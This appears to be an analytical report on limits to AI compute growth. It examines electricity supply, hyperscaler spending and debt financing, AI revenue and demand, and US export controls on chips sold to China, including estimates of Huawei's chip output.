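A solar-powered data centre also needs storage to run all night. If panels produce a quarter of their peak output on average, supplying a steady 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels and about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 dark hours. Most grid batteries run down after a few hours. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, largely to smooth their own demand, which can swing by more than half of capacity within a second.

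Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania once it restarts. That reactor can generate about 835 MW, less than Colossus 2 can draw. Few other closed plants are fit to restart, and small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories, are still years away (Mother Jones, 2025).

### Flexible demand and distant sites

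Grids have a lot of spare capacity because engineers build them for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A Duke University study calculated how many data centres could use that spare capacity if they cut back during those hours. Ostrovsky reports that if the data centres used 0.25% less electricity a year, grids would have room for 76 GW of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the study found room for roughly 100 GW in the near term without new power stations or lines.

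The cost would be small. A 0.25% reduction equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years loses about $6,000 of its value a year, so 22 idle hours would waste about $15. Training runs can pause and resume, but chatbot users expect answers even on hot afternoons. The study covered whole regions, so a local line or transformer could still be too small for a particular site.

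Flexible demand could make room for another 76 GW and save several years of construction. But if American AI demand grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, it would fill that room by mid-2028, rising from 22 GW to 98 GW in ln(98/22) / ln 1.8 = 2.6 years.

Developers can also split one training run among several sites to use spare power from many places, although the total power needed stays the same. Each site processes different data and regularly exchanges updates with the others over fibre-optic cables, so they all keep the same model. According to Modern Power Systems, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky's later figure is 10 GW. The largest American power station generates about 7 GW. Epoch AI has described a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers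 to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### Data centres in orbit

Computers on satellites need no grid connection. In some orbits, their solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. Their waste heat goes into space instead of warming the Earth. The American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. SpaceX has proposed far larger fleets.

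Cooling is harder in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. Each side of a radiator at temperature T gives off

heat per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

where ε is about 0.9 for a good radiating surface and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 60°C, or 333 kelvin, a panel radiates about 630 watts per square metre from each side. A 1 GW data centre would need 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, plus some extra for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Its solar panels, at 25% efficiency, would cover about 3 square kilometres. The radiators are therefore feasible, but their mass adds to the cost of launch.

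If the satellites weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, 1 GW of them weighs 20,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $30 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, a commonly quoted price for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. On the ground, 1 GW of electricity for five years would cost about $3 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost $4 billion. Google's researchers suggested in 2025 that launch prices could fall to that level by the mid-2030s, and that launch would then cost about as much per year as electricity on the ground.

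Orbital data centres might matter in the late 2030s, but they are too expensive to relieve a power shortage before 2030. Technicians also cannot easily replace failed chips in orbit, and radiation damages electronics.

### The United States and China

China has much less trouble supplying power. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured its AI centres and reported that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, the energy analyst Caroline Wang told the Delaware Valley Journal. In 2025 it added 434 GW of wind and solar alone, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to TechTrenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

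These totals overstate the difference, because wind and solar farms usually produce well below their maximum. At 15–20% of capacity, China's 434 GW would supply 65–87 GW on average. That is still two to three times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The upper figure is also close to the Chinese forecast of 774 TWh in 2030, which is an average of 88 GW.

China has plenty of electricity but only about 10% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Spare power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but for now they have too few chips of any kind. American companies have the chips but struggle to connect them to power. If this gets harder, some American-designed chips will go to countries with spare power, which would change where computing happens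 more than how much there is. A worldwide shortage of turbines and transformers would reduce the total amount of computing.

### Would a power shortage stop growth?

Some analysts expect a shortage of electricity to end the boom soon. The research firm Gartner reports that access to power, rather than chips, could become the bottleneck by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, also calls the grid the real bottleneck. In November the IEA counted 93 large AI data centres with about 50 GW of projected capacity.

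Ostrovsky replies that companies willing to pay for AI chips can also pay for power. By Ho and colleagues' figures, five years of electricity costs a tenth as much as the H100 that uses it. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost would rise by 9%. If the price rose fivefold, the combined cost would rise by 36%, about what a year of improvement in price-performance saves. AI companies can therefore afford gas turbines, batteries and other expensive ways of getting power that most customers would reject.

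Chip sales also suggest that power was not the main limit on the world's total computing capacity in 2026. The makers of AI chips and memory had sold almost everything they could produce. If buyers had lacked the power to run the chips they had bought, they would have cut their orders. Some chips may be unused for lack of power, but too few to have visibly reduced demand.

A company that outbids others for a turbine gets it sooner, but someone else waits longer, so paying more does not immediately increase supply. Even if AI companies could buy all the electricity American industry uses, an average of 120 GW, their demand would absorb it in about three years if it grew 1.8-fold a year. They would also meet resistance long before then. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in PJM's region were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed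 up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Others blame poor forecasting by the grid operator.

A sudden halt by 2030 is therefore unlikely, but electricity will probably slow growth around then unless chip supply or money does first. Once AI companies have used the grid's spare capacity and bought the power that others will sell, their compute can grow only as fast as their power supply multiplied by efficiency. If the power available to them grew 10% a year and efficiency still improved 40%, AI compute would grow 54% a year, doubling every 19 months instead of every nine.

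## How long can spending keep growing?

Rising budgets account for about two thirds of the recent growth in new compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown 70% a year since early 2023, when OpenAI released that model. Hyperscalers' spending is a fair guide to the world's, since they owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

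### Capital expenditure to 2030

The yearly figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which averages analysts' forecasts for the later years. Vanguard labels the 2026 figure "actual", but it must be partly a forecast, because the year isn't over.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | Change from year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
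| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about +40% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about +10% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about −10% |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about +10% |

Spending had shown no sign of slowing by autumn 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Some of the increase in spending covers higher memory prices and adds no computing power.

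Other forecasts imply a plateau or much slower growth after 2027. In June, Goldman Sachs forecast that the same four companies would spend $5.3 trillion over the five years to 2030, investingLive (2026) reports. Subtracting the $725 billion that Goldman expected for 2026 leaves an average of $1.14 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The market research firm Dell'Oro forecasts that spending on all the world's data centres will rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, according to Fibre Systems. That is growth of about 14% a year.

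These forecasts deserve limited trust, because analysts have repeatedly underestimated the boom. Their consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) predicted a fall of 20–30% in a year when spending nearly doubled. The forecast plateau after 2027 may come more from a habit of assuming that booms level off than from knowledge of companies' plans.

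Several forecasters also have a commercial interest in the boom. Goldman Sachs earns fees when technology companies sell shares and bonds. Apollo, an investment firm whose chief economist publishes some of the most widely quoted comparisons, leads a group of lenders that finances AI chips. Vanguard sells funds that hold the hyperscalers' shares, and many of the analysts behind the consensus work for banks and brokers. These interests would tend to raise their forecasts, so they don't explain why the forecasts flatten.

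### AI's share of the economy

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to measure AI investment more precisely. It subtracts what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, then adds private companies and companies outside the United States. The result is a forecast of $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

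The table's estimates for hyperscalers, telecoms and housing come from Slok (2026), *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, published by Apollo. The estimates for AI investment come from Goldman, and the estimate for computing infrastructure comes from Epoch AI. The railway figure is a common estimate among historians.

| Investment | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI, world | 2026 | 0.9% |
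| AI, world (forecast) | 2028 | 1.4% |
| AI, United States | 2026 | 1.8% |
| AI, United States (forecast) | 2028 | 2.8% |
| US data centres, computers and networking | early 2026 | 1.4% |
| Hyperscalers, compared with US GDP (forecast) | 2027–2029 | about 3% |
| US telecoms boom | 2000 | 1.2% |
| US housing boom | 2005 | 6.6% |
| British railway mania | 1847 | about 7% |

Slok's 3% is somewhat too high for American investment, because the hyperscalers build partly abroad. Roeloffs (2026) reports in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* that the research firm TS Lombard expects the American build-out to overtake the railways of the late nineteenth century as the country's biggest infrastructure project. But 2% of GDP is at the bottom of the 2–5% range that Goldman Sachs gives for the peaks of earlier technology booms.

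History therefore leaves room for AI investment to grow, but at 70% a year it would use that room up quickly. Starting from 0.9% of world output in 2026, it would pass 5% after

ln(5 / 0.9) / ln 1.7 = 3.2 years

or in about 2029. If the world economy grew 5% a year in money terms, that would take about four months longer. Without that growth, AI investment would pass 10% of world output after four and a half years and equal all of it after nine. Spending can't keep growing at this rate into the mid-2030s unless AI makes the economy itself grow far faster than it ever has.

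Spending growth could also end abruptly. Slok calculates that hyperscalers' spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of US GDP a year, compared with 0.5 for housing investment at its fastest, and warns that the spending could fall at a similar pace. American housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008.

### If spending levels off

If spending stopped growing and only price-performance kept improving, the amount of compute added each year would double every 2.6 years instead of every nine months. For several years, the total stock would grow faster than the yearly additions.

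The table compares three paths that all start with purchases of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a stock of 53 million at the end of that year. It ignores retired chips. The middle row applies the growth rates in Vanguard's consensus to Goldman's $1 trillion.

| Spending after 2026 | World AI investment in 2030 | Stock at end of 2030, in H100-equivalents | Average growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
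| Flat | $1 trillion | 320 million | 57% a year |
| Analysts' consensus | $1.5 trillion | 450 million | 70% a year |
| Grows 70% a year | $8.4 trillion | 1.4 billion | 2.3-fold a year |

If the analysts are right, the world will have about a third as much AI compute at the end of 2030 as it would if spending kept growing at 70%. That would still be more than eight times as much as at the end of 2026.

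### The headroom argument

The companies that train the largest models could run into a limit even if the world's spending keeps growing at 70%. Josh You of Epoch AI made this argument in May 2026. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world has. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year.
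2. They could do this because most AI compute belonged to someone else or served other purposes. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the compute in operation, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half.
3. This headroom may be gone within a few years if the leaders keep outgrowing the industry.
4. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips.
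5. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The fourth step is, if anything, understated. If price-performance improves 30% a year, spending would have to grow 4 / 1.3 = 3.1-fold a year for compute to grow fourfold. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of world output.

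The timing is less certain. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead of tripling, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew fourfold a year from a 20% share, the two companies would need all of the world's compute by late 2029. Google and Meta are unlikely to give up their own chips, so the limit would come sooner. But OpenAI's growth may already be slowing. It planned to have data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and You calculates that at 12 GW, its power capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

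A developer can gain computing power by taking a larger share of what already exists, but this doesn't increase the total. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but those chips already existed.

Developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute, so You doesn't predict that AI progress would stop when the headroom runs out.

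### From cash flow to debt

Hyperscalers paid for most of the boom with operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to company filings from 2023 to early 2026 and found that operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year while capital expenditure was growing 70%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

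Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that this had already happened in the second quarter. In the third, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch AI's trends had implied that Google would reach this point in early 2027 and Meta in late 2027. A European fine and inventory for chip sales accounted for part of Google's shortfall. Microsoft still had cash left over. Together, the four companies had a surplus of $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

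A company can spend more than its cash flow and still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest goes on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If buildings last 20 years on average, $1 trillion of spending lowers profits by

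$650 billion / 6 + $350 billion / 20 = $126 billion a year

Profits can therefore look healthy for several years after the cash has gone, but the charges keep coming even if demand falls.

The hyperscalers are raising the difference from outside investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has sold $85 billion of new shares and that Amazon has issued bonds. FactSet (2026) reports that the companies are also turning to large leases. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

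Shareholders have had mixed reactions to heavy spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its October results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and Amazon's fell by about 7%. But both companies had missed profit forecasts, and investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business. Microsoft's shares rose, although it was also spending heavily.

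### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers, so they are a harder test of whether investors will keep paying. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project, and investors agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

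About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. The lenders, led by funds that Apollo manages, lend to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining shortfall on the safer part of the debt.

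| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | If Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | repaid last, without support |

If lenders had demanded 8.5% on the A2 debt, as they did on the B debt, interest would have cost $660 million more a year. Broadcom's promise to protect the A2 debt is worth at most that much a year, because part of the difference in rates reflects that A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders.

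Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. The case shows that investors will lend large sums against revenue that doesn't exist yet. But they accepted most of the risk only because Broadcom and Google shared it, and both companies also depend on the AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic could default just as the chips lost their resale value and Broadcom's and Google's sales dropped.

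The next deals would also have to be far larger. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, that could cost $1 trillion. Anthropic's compute commitments total $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

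The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital the main bottleneck. It makes this claim alongside a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to rent out AI chips. These companies know the loan market well, but they would benefit if investors believed more capital was the solution.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Lenders are counting on revenue, which until recently grew even faster than spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). They attribute much of the latest increase to coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through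 cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, which is only slightly above the $65 billion reported for the end of July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also went from an operating profit to a loss. Rijo puts that loss at $567 million and attributes it to $5 billion of short-term compute.

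OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged in two months and 20% below its target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in one quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to one poorly received model. The stall shows how quickly a borrower's prospects can change, but two months at one company are too little to show that the whole market is saturating, and investors had just paid $81 billion for Anthropic's shares.

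Even at its highest, this revenue has been small compared with the investment. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. If that hardware and those buildings lose 12.6% of their value a year, as in the example above, the loss is about $230 billion a year, which exceeds the revenue. The comparison is somewhat unfair because companies use many AI chips to select advertisements and recommend videos, and the revenue estimate leaves out that income.

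### Is there enough demand?

The best evidence that companies aren't overbuilding is that customers want more AI than the chips can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the world could produce. It assumes that one large open model, Kimi K2.6, runs on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. It calculates how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and fetch the data from memory, then corrects the result using 111 real test runs.

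These chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million in reply to the very long requests coding agents often send. Epoch AI puts possible demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and estimates that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, high-end demand would catch up with supply even for short requests in ln(20 / 4) / ln(10 / 3.4) = 1.5 years, or by mid-2027. For long requests, high-end demand may already exceed supply.

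Prices support this estimate. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to You. In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

The tenfold figure is less reliable. It comes from counts of tokens at Google and across the industry, which mix expensive models with cheap ones and include summaries that users didn't choose to pay for. Many subscribers also pay a flat fee. As Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American, a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so providers limit heavy use. Some of the unmet demand would disappear if everyone had to pay the full cost, and only paying customers can finance more chips.

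### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Some economists think the world should be spending far more on compute. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, investment in compute leads to AI that can automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. According to the model, this investment could exceed 10% of world output.

Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value, so getting there even a year earlier could justify enormous spending. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that the best investment for 2025 in their simulations was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The best level was still about 15% of world output when they assumed that investors were unsure how much work AI could automate and that some of the benefits of research went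 to competitors.

Real investors spend about 1%. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, including fear of future taxes and regulation, but say they can't fully explain the gap. *GATE* also leaves out some obstacles. In the model, a single planner makes every decision for the good of society, so nobody has to persuade a lender or worry that a rival will take the profits. The model also assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task and that software can replace manual workers without robots. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

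*GATE* is therefore weak evidence about what investors will do, but it does show that spending need not stop at a fixed share of GDP. If AI began to raise world output by 10% or 20% a year, the historical peaks of 5–7% of GDP would no longer be a useful guide.

### What would have to be true

Spending can keep growing 70% a year until 2030 only if revenue grows rapidly too. By then, the world would have invested almost $20 trillion in AI, and those assets would lose about $2.5 trillion of value a year. To cover that loss alone, generative AI's revenue would have to grow twelvefold from $200 billion in a little over four years, or about 80% a year. Its revenue has grown faster than that so far, but no industry has sustained such growth at that size.

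Outside investors would also have to provide most of the money. If the hyperscalers' cash flow matched their spending in 2026 and kept growing 23% a year while spending grew 70%, it would cover only (1.23 / 1.7)⁴ = 27% of their 2030 spending. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply over $4 trillion that year. They might do so if AI were visibly replacing a large part of the world's paid work, but probably not if it only led to better chatbots and coding tools.

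A slowdown requires much less. Spending would slow if revenue growth fell towards the 20–30% a year that You and Bye give for mature technology companies, or if lenders decided that they already held too much AI debt. Even the plateau in the analysts' consensus depends on strong demand. By 2030 it would lead to depreciation of nearly $1 trillion a year, which generative AI could cover only if its revenue grew about 45% a year. Income from advertising and other cloud services would lower the required growth rate, and the brokerage LPL (2026) calculates that revenue must grow by more than 30% a year to earn a good return.

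If revenue grew more slowly than that, companies would have reason to cut spending rather than hold it steady. Halving spending in one year would reduce new compute by about a third, even if chips became 30% more cost-effective.

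## Have export controls slowed the growth of computing?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, and some of its allies have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. The controls have left Chinese companies with far less AI compute than they want. They have probably had a much smaller effect on the world's total computing power, because other customers have been eager to buy what China could not.

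### Chips, machines and remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export chips above a certain performance. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which every advanced chip factory uses. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

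Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines, and Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines at all. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of equipment to the US controls through the rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

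A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and send its work there over the internet. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipments to China don't prevent this.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | ban on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better; controls on advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | tighter limits that also cover the modified chips Nvidia had designed for China |
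| December 2024 | controls on HBM and more equipment |
| January 2025 | "diffusion rule" requiring licences for advanced chips across most of the world |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries |

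The diffusion rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have set different limits for different groups of countries. BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the 18 months before that, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

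BIS loosened the controls in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. IFP explains that the rule caps a supplier's sales of each product to China at half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers, and estimates that this would allow up to a million H200s. Suppliers must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.

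### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) says its latest rule, RIN 0694-AK50, should stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

Under the main test described in the law firm guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. About 760 H100s have that combined speed, and they would need 20 years at peak speed to repeat the largest known training run. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

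Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies that run data centres in these countries are exempt, as are systems for online shops and social media, which the department considers less dangerous. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

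The rule affected business almost at once. According to *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business since the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so some details may still change.

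### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips for Nvidia. The average Ascend chip is also much slower. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure is only 6%.

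Epoch AI bases its estimate on how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips of each type that memory would equip. In the last column of the table, an Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 of an H100 and the older 910C as 0.8, the values that Epoch AI's totals imply.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
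| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of Huawei's compute in 2026 uses Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. The memory controls will therefore have taken about two years to reach their full effect.

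Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which also have limited uses. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the speed of the 950DT. This is fast enough for processing a user's request, because the chip does many calculations on each number it reads. Generating the reply is slower, because the chip has to read the model's weights again and again.

HBM will remain scarce for several years. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may use 100,000 by the end of 2028, by SemiAnalysis's figures. Even so, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

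| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined advantage over Huawei with only Chinese HBM | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The second row grows because Nvidia's chips keep improving faster than Huawei's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, uses older lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density until 2030.

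Peak speed may overstate or understate Huawei's position, depending on the task. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, compared with 1% by peak speed. But Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

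### Other estimates of Huawei's output

Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes differ widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) gives a median case and a deliberately high one, along with figures from SemiAnalysis and the US government.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Compute compared with Nvidia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all of China) | not given | not given |
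| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | not given | not given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, mainly because nobody outside China knows how much foreign material Huawei had stockpiled. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had enough dies for far more chips than it could finish, because it was short of HBM.

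SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. It projected that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre and finer chips by then and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that Ascend production needed at most 20,000 a month.

All these estimates put Huawei's share of compute below 10%, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so an error in those figures would affect both estimates. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI chips, so China's total output is somewhat higher than Huawei's.

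### Why China received so few H200s

The January rule should have given China far more compute than this. The policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire AI compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% Huawei chips, and the rest would be smuggled or made illegally abroad. If a B300 has about 2.5 times the compute of an H100, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, including nearly half a million H200s.

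Sales were much lower. According to the newsletter AI Central, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no plans to resume them.

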